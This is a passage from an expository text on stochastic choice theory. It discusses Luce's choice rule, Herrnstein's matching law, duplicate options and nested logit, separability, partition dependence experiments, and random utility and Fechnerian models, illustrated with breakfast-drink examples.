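The breakfast record can't test the constant-ratio rule, because any three positive shares from a single menu fit some set of weights. A test requires several menus that overlap. Luce's original theorem assumed data on every possible menu, and a later one with Patrick Suppes covered data on every pair. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm observe that most experiments and surveys have neither kind of data, so they worked out what the rule implies for any collection of menus.

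Suppose an observer sees someone's choices from the menu {tea, coffee, water} and from three other menus, each pairing milk with one of those drinks. No two drinks appear together on more than one menu, so the observer can't compare their odds across menus. But the observer can multiply odds around a loop of drinks. If the odds are 2 to 1 for tea against coffee on the menu of three, 1 to 2 for coffee against milk, and 1 to 1 for milk against tea, the product is 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1. If the person had instead chosen coffee and milk equally often, the product would have been 2, and no weights could have fitted the data. Exchange rates work in a similar way, since changing pounds into euros, euros into dollars and dollars back into pounds should, fees aside, return the original sum. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that choice data fit Luce's rule if and only if the product around every loop is 1, a condition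 they call the General Product Rule.

The theorem bears on which menus an experiment should include. If the observer dropped the menu of three and kept only the pairs with milk, every drink would still get a weight. But with no loops between menus, any data would fit, so the observer couldn't discover that the weights were wrong. If the only menus were {tea, coffee} and {milk, juice}, the observer couldn't even compare the weight of tea with that of milk, because each pair's weights could be scaled independently. To predict choices from a new menu, the observer needs a chain of overlapping menus that links all the new menu's options.

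Options that an agent never picks are also a problem, because Luce weights are positive and so can't produce a probability of exactly zero. Echenique and Saito give the example of Alice, who usually chooses wine over beer but sometimes has the beer, and who never has soda when she could have wine. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm handle this by leaving out the options that an agent never picks from a menu and applying the rule to the rest. In practice, it is hard to tell "never" from "rarely". If Alice had a 3 per cent chance of choosing soda each evening, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that she didn't choose it once in 100 evenings.

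Sample size is the biggest practical obstacle. According to *Average choice* (Ahn, Echenique and Saito, 2015), Luce calculated that a reliable test of the constant-ratio rule would need several thousand observations, far more than most experiments can collect. In smaller samples, estimates of the odds are too imprecise to test the rule. Suppose the true odds of tea against coffee rise from 2 to 2.2 when the water runs out. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, an observer would need more than 8,000 mornings with each menu, or about 22 years of each.

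Ahn and colleagues therefore propose a test that uses averages, which are more stable. It applies when the options can be described by quantities, such as the grams of sugar and milligrams of caffeine in a drink. Under Luce's rule, the average drink that someone chooses from two menus combined must lie on the straight line between the averages they choose from each menu separately. An observer can check this from the averages alone, without estimating any odds.

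Even a very large sample of choices between pairs might not favour Luce's rule over rival theories. In an older theory by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their strengths, whereas in Luce's rule it depends on the ratio of their weights. Bower found that the two theories' predictions for pairs generally differ by less than one percentage point, so data that fit Luce's rule well will usually fit Thurstone's theory too.

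### Herrnstein's matching law

Luce's weights come from the choices themselves, so it would be useful to compare them with an independent measure of what the options are worth. Psychologists who study animals have one because they control the rewards. In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (1961), Herrnstein reported an experiment in which three hungry pigeons could peck at two keys, a red one on the left and a white one on the right. Some pecks earned four seconds' access to grain.

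Each key had its own timer, which made a reward ready after an irregular interval, and the next peck on that key collected it. Herrnstein varied the intervals but kept the total at 40 rewards an hour. The average intervals for the two keys were 3 and 3 minutes, 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or 1.8 and 9 minutes. In another arrangement, one key had a reward ready every 1.5 minutes on average and the other gave none. Each arrangement lasted for at least 16 sessions of about 90 minutes, and Herrnstein analysed the last five sessions.

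He found that each key's share of the pecks was close to its share of the rewards, with a largest discrepancy of about eight percentage points. This is the matching law:

pecks on A / all pecks = rewards from A / all rewards.

The matching law has the same form as Luce's rule, with the number of rewards as the weight. When one key supplied five-sixths of the food, pigeons gave it roughly five-sixths of their pecks.

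Herrnstein points out in *Sobre a lei do efeito* (2008), a Portuguese translation of a 1970 article, that the pigeons pecked about 100 times for each reward, so the result was not trivial. If every peck had earned a reward, the two shares would have been equal by definition. Instead, when the two keys supplied equal amounts of food, a key's share of the pecks could have been anything from 0.5 to 99.5 per cent.

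Matching depended on a 1.5-second delay after each change of keys, during which no peck could earn a reward. Without the delay, two of Herrnstein's pigeons gave only 50 and 56 per cent of their pecks to the left key, which supplied about 66 per cent of the rewards. He suggested that they sometimes got food immediately after switching, which rewarded them for going back and forth. He also thought that a longer delay might push the pecks further towards the richer key than matching predicts. Rats also departed from matching in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*. Rats with and without damage to one part of the brain divided their responses more evenly than the rewards were divided, and those with the damage came closer to matching.

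Pecking one key five times as often as the other can't mean that the pigeons liked its food five times as much, because both keys gave the same grain. At most, it shows what each key was worth to them as a source of food. Herrnstein's explanation in 1961 was simpler. He proposed that a pigeon pecks each key at a rate proportional to the food it gets there, without comparing the two keys. Its share of pecks on each key would then match the share of its food that came from that key.

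The timers may also explain why the pigeons divided their pecks. When the timers averaged 1.8 and 9 minutes, about 50 rewards became ready on one key during a session and about 10 on the other. Each reward stayed ready until the pigeon collected it. A pigeon that used only the richer key would miss the 10 on the other, but it could collect most of them with regular short visits. Dividing its pecks was therefore a good way to get food, however strongly it preferred the richer key.

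Herrnstein noted in the later article that the chance of winning in a casino is the same on every play, so the number of wins is proportional to the number of plays. If the keys worked like that, a pigeon that wanted as much food as possible would never peck the poorer key. There is evidence that animals respond to this difference. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration*, a review, describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between identical doses of cocaine. On one side, only every second or every fourth run of five responses earned a dose. If the monkeys had divided their choices in proportion to the chances of a dose, they would have chosen that side a third or a fifth of the time, but they consistently chose the other side. When experimenters used timers like Herrnstein's, the animals' choices fitted the matching law well.

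An animal that always chooses one side also satisfies the matching law, since it makes all its responses and gets all its rewards on that side. But that side's share of choices is 100 per cent whether the other side gives rewards half as often or a quarter as often.

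## What adds up and what does not

Tea has a Luce weight of 6 in the breakfast record and coffee has a weight of 3. Their values combine differently depending on whether the person picks tea or coffee, drinks both, or waits for a host to bring one or the other, so the two together are not always worth 9. Observers can also make mistakes by adding up picks of options that hardly differ, or picks from different menus.

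### Adding up picks

Because the options exclude one another, their probabilities on a single menu add up:

P(tea or coffee, A) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

A person who had tea on 60 mornings and coffee on 30, and never had both on the same morning, had one or the other on 90 mornings. If someone sometimes has both, the sum counts some mornings twice.

Luce weights add up too. Together, tea and coffee have a weight of 9 against water's 1, which again gives 90 per cent. The 9 measures how readily the person picks one of the two drinks when free to choose either. We can't infer anything from it about a breakfast with both drinks, because that was never an option. Logit utilities don't add up even when the person picks only one drink. The utility of the group is the logarithm of 9, or 2.20, whereas the utilities of tea and coffee sum to 2.89.

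### Splitting one option into two

Suppose the household has two mugs for tea, one white and one blue, and the person uses whichever is nearer. An observer who records the mugs as separate options finds 30 teas in the white mug, 30 teas in the blue mug, 30 coffees and 10 waters. Tea still accounts for 60 mornings, but no single option is now chosen more often than coffee. If the blue mug breaks, Luce's rule keeps the remaining weights in the ratio 30 to 30 to 10, so it predicts that tea will fall to 43 per cent of choices, level with coffee. But the person would presumably drink as much tea as before, all of it from the white mug.

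Two options are duplicates if they differ in nothing the agent cares about. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu raised the problem duplicates cause for Luce's theory, which is now usually illustrated with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue. The commuter doesn't care about colour, so any two of the three options would split the choices evenly. By Luce's rule all three must then have the same weight, so the rule predicts that repainting the buses cuts the commuter's driving from a half to a third. With nine colours of bus, it predicts a tenth.

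Common sense suggests that the car keeps its half and the buses get a quarter each, because the blue bus takes its passengers from the red one. Adding the blue bus then raises the odds of choosing the car over the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the constant-ratio rule.

Duplicates can even reverse an apparent preference. In an example from Gul and colleagues, someone chooses a bus over a train 60 per cent of the time, whatever the bus's colour. When buses of three colours and the train are all available, each bus gets 20 per cent and the train gets 40. Anyone who saw only the pairs would conclude that the person prefers every bus to the train, and anyone who saw only the full menu would conclude the opposite. (Luce's rule, with weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, would leave the train with 18 per cent.)

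Luce's rule gives sensible results when every option has the same number of copies. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, imagined someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then choosing again from k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Luce's rule implies that it does, since the total weight of each drink is multiplied by k. If the commuter also had two identical cars, the rule would give each of the four vehicles a probability of a quarter, and driving would keep its half. But real menus are rarely so balanced, and a shop may stock nine brands of tea and one of coffee.

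### Allowing for similarity

The most common repair is nested choice, in which the analyst sorts similar options into groups called nests. The commuter first decides between the car and the bus, and then picks a colour. In the version that economists use most, the nested logit model, the weight of a nest is

(w₁^(1/μ) + w₂^(1/μ) + …)^μ,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights its members would have alone, and μ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The more alike the members are, the smaller μ should be. If the car and each bus have a weight of 1, the nest of two buses has a weight of 2^μ, which gives these shares in percentages:

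| μ | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 41 | 29 | 29 |
| Close to 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

When μ is 1, the model is the same as Luce's rule. When μ is near 0, the second bus adds almost nothing to the nest, as one would expect. Values in between suit options that are similar but not interchangeable, such as an express bus and a stopping bus.

The model depends on the analyst grouping the right options into nests. A passenger who loves blue might regard a blue bus and a blue tram as closer substitutes than two buses of different colours, so the obvious nest of two buses may be wrong. The analyst can't infer the right grouping from a single table of shares. If a commuter drives on 50 days out of 100 and takes each bus on 25, the buses may be duplicates, or they may be quite different options that are each half as attractive as the car, with Luce weights of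 2 for the car and 1 for each bus. To tell these cases apart, an observer has to see what happens when the blue bus stops running. The red bus's share would rise to a half if the buses are duplicates, but only to a third if the Luce weights are right.

Gul and colleagues try to derive similarity from the choices. In their model, the attribute rule, each option is a bundle of attributes, and each attribute has a value. The agent picks an attribute with a probability proportional to its value, then picks one of the options that have it. Suppose the attribute shared by the buses has a value of 3 and the train's attribute has a value of 2. If there is one bus, it gets 3/5 of the choices. If there are three, they split the same 3/5 equally, so each gets 1/5.

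An option can also have several attributes, which a simple set of nests doesn't allow. In another of their examples, airline r flies to two destinations, s flies only to the first and t only to the second. The traveller likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline. When only r and s are available, r gets all the choices of the second destination and half the choices of the first, or 3/4 overall. It gets 3/4 against t for the same reason. When all three are available, s and t together duplicate r, though neither does alone, so r gets half the choices of each destination, or 1/2 overall. Luce's rule would predict 3/5.

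Gul and colleagues define duplicates by how the agent treats them, whatever they look like. A red bus and a blue bus are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes the probability of choosing any of the remaining options. This must hold for every menu. Suppose a train is as popular as the red bus. If the train replaces the red bus when the only alternative is the car, the car is still chosen half the time. But if it replaces the red bus when the car and the blue bus are available, the car's share falls from a half to a third, because the traveller now has three different ways to travel. So the train is not a duplicate of the red bus, although the smaller menu alone would suggest that it was.

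This definition doesn't rely on the analyst's opinion about buses, but it requires choices from many different menus. The model also assumes that removing a duplicate leaves the probabilities of dissimilar options unchanged. Without that many menus, someone has to decide in advance which options are alike, and engineers who use Luce's rule to teach machines what people value face the same decision.

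### Having both

Having both tea and coffee is a separate option, and its value may differ from the sum of the values of tea alone and coffee alone. Suppose someone values tea at 10 and coffee at 4, with having neither set at 0. A second hot drink adds little to a breakfast, so having both might be worth only 11. Coffee would then add 4 if they had no tea, but only 1 if they already had it. Economists call such goods substitutes. Complements are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, like bread and butter for someone who would never eat butter on its own.

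*Separability*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, has an example in which the values do add up. Someone wants only wealth and fame, and wealth counts twice as much as fame.

| | First alone | Second alone | Sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and coffee | 10 | 4 | 14 | 11 |
| Bread and butter | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Wealth and fame | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Records of single picks can't show which of these patterns applies. If a person always has to choose between tea and coffee, their choices don't show how much they would enjoy the coffee after the tea. In his study of newspapers, Gentzkow mainly had to estimate how far the value of reading both editions differed from the sum of their separate values. He could do so only because some people read both.

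Someone who cares about ten things that can each be present or absent may face 1,024 combinations of them. If the values of the things add up, ten numbers are enough to work out the value of every combination, with absence counting as zero. *Separability* explains when this is possible, using the choice of a flat. Suppose a tenant cares only about size, location and rent. Value is additive if each attribute has its own value and the value of a flat is always their sum. For example, if 40 square metres is worth 1, a central location is worth 2 and a rent of £500 is worth −1, a flat with all three is worth 2.

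For this to work, the tenant's preferences must be strongly separable. When two flats share some attributes, the tenant's preference between them must not depend on what those shared attributes are. Imagine a tenant who would rather have 50 square metres in the centre than 40 at the beach if both cost £500, but who prefers the beach flat if both cost £400. Additive values would require

size(50) + location(centre) + rent(500) > size(40) + location(beach) + rent(500),

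size(40) + location(beach) + rent(400) > size(50) + location(centre) + rent(400).

After the rent cancels in each line, the two lines contradict each other. No set of values can fit this tenant, even if they always prefer a larger flat, a better location and a lower rent when nothing else changes.

Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability is sufficient as well as necessary for an additive representation, provided that at least three attributes matter and the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. With infinitely many combinations, the theorem may need a further technical condition, and with only two attributes, a different condition replaces strong separability. If the range of possible flats is rich enough, the values are also unique apart from their zero and unit. That puts them on an interval scale, which previously required lotteries. Suppose the tenant would accept a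 rise in rent from £400 to £500, but no higher, for either ten more square metres or a move to the centre. The extra space and the move must then be worth the same amount, whatever the tenant's attitude to gambling.

Many sensible preferences are not separable. *Separability* gives the example of ranking all the courses at a university and signing up for the top four, which might be a mistake because all four might teach the same statistics. Another of its examples is a person who cares about their own pleasure and that of three friends, but wants all four to be equally happy. This person would like the third friend to be at 2 when the other three people are at 2, and at 8 when they are at 8. One response is that the list of attributes left out equality, which the person also wants. That may be right in this case, but an analyst who is free to add attributes can't test additivity, just as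 one who is free to redescribe options can't test alpha.

The same issue arises over time, since a record of 100 mornings is a combination of 100 choices. Someone may like a glass of wine now and then but not every day, so wine tonight is worth more to them if they had none yesterday. If they drink it on one evening in ten, that may be the pattern they like best, so we can't infer that wine is worth a ninth as much to them as going without.

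### Getting one without knowing which

"Tea or coffee" can also describe what someone expects to receive. A guest hears that the host is making one or the other, but not which. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in the 1960s that assigns a desirability to any proposition, including this one. Roughly, it measures how much the agent would welcome the news that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, and the agent doesn't rule out both of them, then

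des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This is an average, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each possibility is. Suppose tea has a desirability of 10 and coffee 4, and the guest gives each a probability of 0.3, because the host might also bring water or nothing. The desirability of "tea or coffee" is then (3 + 1.2)/0.6 = 7. If the guest thought tea twice as likely as coffee, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it would be (6 + 1.2)/0.9 = 8. These probabilities are the guest's beliefs about what the host will do, not choice frequencies, even when the numbers match those in the breakfast record.

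An average can't be higher than the better possibility or lower than the worse one, so a guest who was expecting tea would be disappointed to hear "tea or coffee". A guest who can choose between them is in a different position. If they are certain to choose tea, the probability of coffee is zero, and the average is 10. With the values used so far, tea and coffee can therefore be worth three different amounts:

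| What the person gets | Value |
|---|---|
| Both drinks | 11 |
| Whichever one they choose | 10 |
| One of the two, each equally likely | 7 |

None of these is worth 14, the sum of the two values.

Jeffrey's formula also deals correctly with duplicates. Suppose the host might bring tea in the white mug or the blue one, each with a probability of 0.15, or coffee with a probability of 0.3. The desirability is (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.2)/0.6, which is still 7. A simple average or sum of 10, 10 and 4 would count tea twice, giving 8 or 24. In the formula, splitting an option also splits its probability, so tea's total contribution stays the same. In Jeffrey's theory, the quantity that adds up is desirability multiplied by probability. Tea contributes 3 and coffee 1.2, and their sum of 4.2 is the desirability of "tea or coffee" multiplied by its probability of 0.6.

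### Adding up different menus

Suppose the person from the breakfast record spends another 100 mornings at an office that has only coffee and water. If their choices follow Luce's rule, they take coffee on 75 of those mornings and water on 25. An observer who put the two records together would get these totals:

| | Tea | Coffee | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| At the office | – | 75 | 25 |
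| Total | 60 | 105 | 35 |

The person chooses tea twice as often as coffee when both are available, but coffee now seems to be the favourite by a wide margin because the office doesn't serve tea. Coffee's higher share at the office (75 per cent, compared with 30 per cent at home) doesn't show that the person likes office coffee better, because the only alternative there is water.

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki use this effect to rank menus. In their model, one menu is weaker than another if every option that appears on both gets at least as large a share on the first. The office menu is weaker than the one at home. A large share on a weak menu may therefore reflect a less attractive option than a small share on a strong one, so anyone who combines shares from both menus needs a way to weight them.

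### The same options in different groups

In the office example the available drinks change, but experiments have shown that people's choices can shift even when only the grouping of the options changes. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005) called this partition dependence in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, and argued that people tend to spread money or choices evenly over whatever categories they see.

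In one study by Fox and colleagues, graduate students divided a hypothetical financial aid budget among families in six income brackets. One group saw five brackets up to $75,000 a year and one above it, while the other saw one bracket up to $75,000 and five above it. The researchers told the students that the brackets were arbitrary. The first group gave 95.9 per cent of the money to families with incomes of $75,000 or less, and the second gave them 47.7 per cent. An even split across the brackets would have given these families 83 and 17 per cent respectively, so both groups favoured poorer families, but the brackets strongly affected how much they gave them.

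*Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories* (Xing, Williams and colleagues, 2020) repeated the study with 121 people at Wesleyan University, where students had been protesting about financial aid and might have had firm opinions. The results were nearly the same: families with incomes up to $75,000 got 94.7 per cent of the budget in one version and 49.4 per cent in the other. In a second experiment, all the participants saw both sets of brackets and were assigned one by the last digit of their student number. The effect remained clear, even though everyone could see that the grouping was a matter of chance.

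A study of charities by Fox and colleagues found a similar pattern. When people divided a donation among one international fund and four local ones, the international fund received 21 per cent on average. When the four local funds appeared under a single heading, it received 55 per cent. This evidence is weaker because the grouped version had two steps. People first divided 100 per cent between international and local funds, then another 100 per cent among the local ones. In Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Leonardo Cohen reviewed a plan to repeat the study and suspected that many people would misunderstand the second step.

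Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated both studies with 607 Americans online. The groups differed by 2.1 standard deviations in the financial aid study, compared with 3.5 in the original, and by 0.4 in the charity study, compared with 1.3. The effect therefore seems real, but its size varies a great deal. Li also repeated a study in which people with more relevant experience had shown less partition dependence. Partition dependence appeared again, but experience made no difference.

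Later experiments did not reproduce one of the original results. People took five sweets from three bowls. Two bowls held one kind of sweet each, and the third held two kinds. People who spread their choices evenly over the four kinds would take an average of 2.5 sweets from the two single-kind bowls combined, and people who spread them evenly over the three bowls would take about 3.3. The average for the original 74 students was between these figures. Reichelson, Zax and colleagues (2017), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, ran the task three times with a total of 219 adults, who took averages of 2.50, 2.59 and 2.49. The last of these experiments used the same kinds of sweets as the original and bowls of different colours. People may know which sweets they like, or the original result may have been due to chance.

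Dividing a budget is also a different task from picking one option, because a person who picks only one thing can't spread their choice around. Tannenbaum, Fox and Goldstein, in *Partitioning Menus to Nudge Single-item Choice*, therefore asked 299 people to pick one item from each of four menus, with a chance of actually receiving one of their picks. Each menu had six items of two types. The researchers listed the three items of one type separately and put the other three together on a single line, still naming each one. People wrote down their choice, so an item on the shared line took no more effort to pick. This table gives the percentage who chose an item of the type shown:

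| Type of item | Listed separately | On one line |
|---|---|---|
| Animal charities | 85 | 53 |
| Science-fiction films | 78 | 54 |
| Behavioural science books | 79 | 32 |
| Popular science magazines | 70 | 28 |

Listing the items separately raised their combined share by 36 percentage points on average. For books and magazines, it changed which type most people chose.

An earlier paper, *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference*, proposed that people compare options within a group more closely, and that close comparison makes each option less attractive when all of them have drawbacks. Tannenbaum and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that listing an item separately draws attention to it, but this should make unpleasant options less popular, and they found no such reversal. The second was that people take a separate listing as a sign that many others choose that item,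 and their later experiments supported this. If so, people are using the layout as information, which may be quite reasonable.

These results make it harder to infer from choices which options are similar. An analyst who fitted a nested model to the charity data might conclude that people regard the three charities on one line as near-duplicates, when the researchers created that nest by how they typed the menu. The results also make it harder to pool choices from different menus, even when the menus contain the same options. If a website showed the animal charities separately to nine visitors in ten and on one line to the rest, their share of the pooled choices would be about 82 per cent. If the proportions were reversed, their share would be about 56 per cent, even with the same visitors and the same six charities.

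## Why choices vary, and whether frequency shows strength of preference

Suppose someone has only tea and coffee in the house and, over 100 mornings, takes tea 60 times and coffee 40 times. We need to know why they sometimes took coffee before we can infer from this split that they want tea a little more. If they had wanted tea more every morning, they could have had it all 100 times.

### Five causes of the same split

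| Cause | How it gives 60 and 40 | What the 60 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | The record covers 100 people, and 60 of them always take tea | How many people prefer tea |
| Changing tastes | The person wants tea on cool mornings, and 60 mornings are cool | How often they prefer tea |
| New information | After 60 mornings of tea they try the coffee, like it better and never go back | How long they took to find out |
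| Slips | They always prefer tea, but on 80 mornings they are half asleep and take whichever tin comes to hand | How alert they are |
| Deliberate randomising | They like a mixture and aim for about three teas to every two coffees | The mixture they like |

The order of the choices would add information, since all the teas come before all the coffees. Following the same people over several mornings would show whether they differ from one another. Changing tastes, slips and deliberate randomising are harder to tell apart, because each can produce a record that looks like repeated tosses of a weighted coin.

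In *Identifying Behavioral Types*, Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) studied when an analyst can work out the mix of causes from how often each option on a single menu is chosen. Suppose a group of 100 people can include some who always take tea, some who always take coffee and some who toss a fair coin. If 60 take tea and 40 take coffee, the group could have 60 tea drinkers, 40 coffee drinkers and no coin-tossers, or 20 tea drinkers, no coffee drinkers and 80 coin-tossers. Kops and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable unless the analyst can pair each type of person with a different option that the type sometimes picks, which is impossible here because there are three types and only two drinks. Where a pairing exists, an analyst who knows how each type divides its choices can calculate how common the types are, barring coincidences in the numbers. The same result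 applies to one person whose state varies from day to day.

### Changing a choice on purpose

Repeating a question immediately helps to separate the causes of varying choices. Moods and information hardly change in a few seconds, so people whose tastes drift, or who have misjudged an option, should give the same answer again, while people who want a mixture may give a different one.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tried this with 80 students in Los Angeles. The students chose between pairs of lotteries, each paying one of four amounts depending on the roll of a four-sided die. In one part of the experiment, ten questions came up several times with others in between, and the experimenters didn't mention the repeats. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the experimenters told the students so in advance.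 They paid each student for only one of these choices, picked at random, so nobody could build up a mix of lotteries.

Ninety per cent of the students changed at least one answer when the repeats were far apart, and 71 per cent did when the repeats came in a row. Nearly all the changes were in four hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better. In one of these, one lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. (Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.) When asked this question three times in a row, 48 per cent of the students changed their answer. On questions with a clearly better lottery, no more than 6 per cent did.

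Students could also sometimes pay one token to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Someone who maximises expected utility would never pay for this, because the toss can't be worth more than the better lottery. In a final questionnaire, 79 per cent of the students who changed their answers when the repeats came in a row said they had done so deliberately. Typical reasons were hedging and diversification.

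A person may have a good reason to randomize between options. In a model that Agranov and Ortoleva use, people are unsure how to value money, so they consider several valuations and go by the lowest. Suppose one lottery is worth $10 on the first valuation and $4 on the second, and another lottery is worth $4 on the first and $10 on the second. The lowest valuation of each is $4. A coin toss between the lotteries is worth something between $4 and $10 on both valuations, so a person who goes by the lowest valuation prefers the toss to either lottery.

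Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate randomising was the main cause of variation in their data. It best explains the 61 per cent of students who varied their answers both when the repeats were far apart and when they were in a row. Another 23 per cent varied only when the repeats were far apart, which fits changing tastes or mistakes. This conclusion assumes that tastes don't change between a question and its immediate repeat. As they acknowledge, a model with a new random shock at each question would also fit the results. The students' own explanations count against that model, though people aren't always right about why they did something.

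The behaviour extends beyond small gambles. When the experimenters multiplied the stakes by ten on one question, half the people still changed their answers. In short experiments on other kinds of choice, 34 per cent changed their answers when choosing between sums of money at different dates, and 42 per cent when dividing money among other people.

Randomising doesn't mean that the options are nearly equal in value. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva held one option fixed, varied the other from row to row of a list, and let people mix the two in any row. Most people mixed in most of the questions, over "very large" ranges of values. It is still unclear how much of this is a real liking for mixtures. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the explanations, and attributed most mixing to ordinary variability in choice and only a small part to a preference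 for mixtures or an inability to rank the options.

### A probability for each ranking

Economists most often describe variation in choices with random utility models. In these models the agent always picks the best option, but the ranking varies from occasion to occasion or person to person. If we rule out ties, a random utility model is a list of rankings with a probability for each. The probability of choosing x from menu A is the total probability of the rankings that put x above every other option in A.

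Three drinks have six possible rankings, and choices from all four menus are enough to find the probability of each. Take the person from the original breakfast record, and suppose that their choices from pairs turn out as Luce's rule predicts. They take coffee on 30 per cent of mornings when all three drinks are available, and on 75 per cent when the tea has run out. The extra 45 points must come from mornings on which they would have had tea first and coffee second. So the ranking tea, coffee, water has a probability of 0.45. In general, the probability of the ranking x, y, z is

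P(y, {y, z}) − P(y, {x, y, z}),

which is the amount by which y gains when x disappears. In percentages, the six rankings come out as follows:

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, water | 75 − 30 | 45 |
| Tea, water, coffee | 25 − 10 | 15 |
| Coffee, tea, water | 86 − 60 | 26 |
| Coffee, water, tea | 14 − 10 | 4 |
| Water, tea, coffee | 67 − 60 | 7 |
| Water, coffee, tea | 33 − 30 | 3 |

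No other probabilities for the six rankings would give the same choices. (If any of the subtractions gave a negative number, no random utility model would fit, because an option would have been chosen more often when the menu grew.) So a person who fits Luce's rule perfectly might have no fixed weights in mind, only a definite ranking that changes from day to day.

With four options, the choices may no longer settle the matter, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn demonstrated in 1998. Imagine two towns where people choose among tea, coffee, milk and water. Half the people in each town have one ranking and half have another:

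| | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Northtown | Tea, coffee, milk, water | Coffee, tea, water, milk |
| Southtown | Tea, coffee, water, milk | Coffee, tea, milk, water |

The towns have no ranking in common, yet their choice frequencies are the same on every menu. If a menu has both tea and coffee, half the people take each. If it has only one of them, everybody takes it. If the choice is only between milk and water, half take each. Tea lovers prefer milk to water in Northtown but water to milk in Southtown. The totals don't show this difference because people take milk or water only when the menu has no tea or coffee, and those menus don't show who the tea lovers are.

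More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since the choice frequencies in the two towns already match on every menu. An observer who followed individuals from one menu to another would see the difference. Without such records, a café would have to guess which cold drink its tea drinkers like.

### When the distribution is unique

Lotteries can also restore uniqueness. Suppose that everyone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, but people differ in how close coffee comes to tea. If water has a value of 0 and tea a value of 1, a person who values coffee above p will choose it over a lottery that gives tea with probability p and water otherwise. If 80 per cent of people choose coffee when p is 0.5 and 30 per cent do so when p is 0.7, then half of them value coffee at between 0.5 and 0.7. An observer can find the whole distribution by trying other values of p. The economists Faruk Gul and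 Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries uniquely determine the distribution for any number of prizes, if everyone maximises expected utility.

Many people don't maximize expected utility, so Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, asked how far that assumption can be relaxed when the prizes are sums of money. Choice frequencies still determine a unique distribution of preferences if people may also differ in how much they mind disappointment, meaning a prize worth less to them than the lottery as a whole. Uniqueness can fail in a slightly different theory, weighted expected utility, in which each prize has a weight as well as a utility. It holds with three prizes but may not with four or more. Lin proves that being close to expected utility or having only a few parameters isn't enough to guarantee uniqueness, and says that what does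 guarantee it is still an open question.

Even when a single distribution over rankings of drinks fits the observed choices, it gives only the fraction of mornings on which tea ranks first, not how strongly the person prefers tea on those mornings. Measuring that strength from frequencies requires a further assumption.

### Frequency as strength of preference

The usual assumption is that people pick an option more reliably the more they prefer it. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter (2023), in *Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference*, trace this idea to Gustav Fechner, who studied in the nineteenth century how the size of a physical stimulus relates to the sensation it causes. Thurstone turned it into a model of choice in 1927, and Debreu gave it a general form in 1958:

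P(a, {a, b}) = F(u(a) − u(b)).

Here F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, so equally good options each get half the choices. F also satisfies F(−x) = 1 − F(x), because the agent always picks either a or b. Thurstone used the cumulative normal distribution for F. The logit rule uses the cumulative logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but slightly thicker tails.

An observer can check some of the formula's consequences without knowing F. Suppose someone takes tea over coffee 60 per cent of the time and coffee over water 70 per cent of the time. The gap between tea and water is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is larger than either, and the person must take tea over water more than 70 per cent of the time. Thurstone's curve and the logit rule both predict 78 per cent. The general condition, called strong transitivity, is that if the agent picks a over b at least half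 the time, and b over c at least half the time, then it must pick a over c with a probability at least as high as the larger of those two.

Another condition compares gaps between four options. If a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides gives

u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d),

so a must beat c at least as often as b beats d. For example, if tea beats coffee exactly as often as milk beats water, then tea must beat milk exactly as often as coffee beats water. Debreu proved that when the options are varied enough, this condition is sufficient for the formula to hold. The utilities are then on an interval scale, and the observer doesn't have to assume a particular shape for F.

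A real experiment has only a few options, and the order of the choice probabilities then leaves a good deal open. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter take three prizes: $25 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $40, and a 10 per cent chance of $100. They calculate the utility gaps for three imaginary people, using a standard family of utility functions:

| Attitude to risk | $25 over the 10% chance | 50% chance over the 10% chance | $25 over the 50% chance |
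|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking | 19.0 | 17.1 | 1.9 |
| Risk-averse | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| More risk-averse | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

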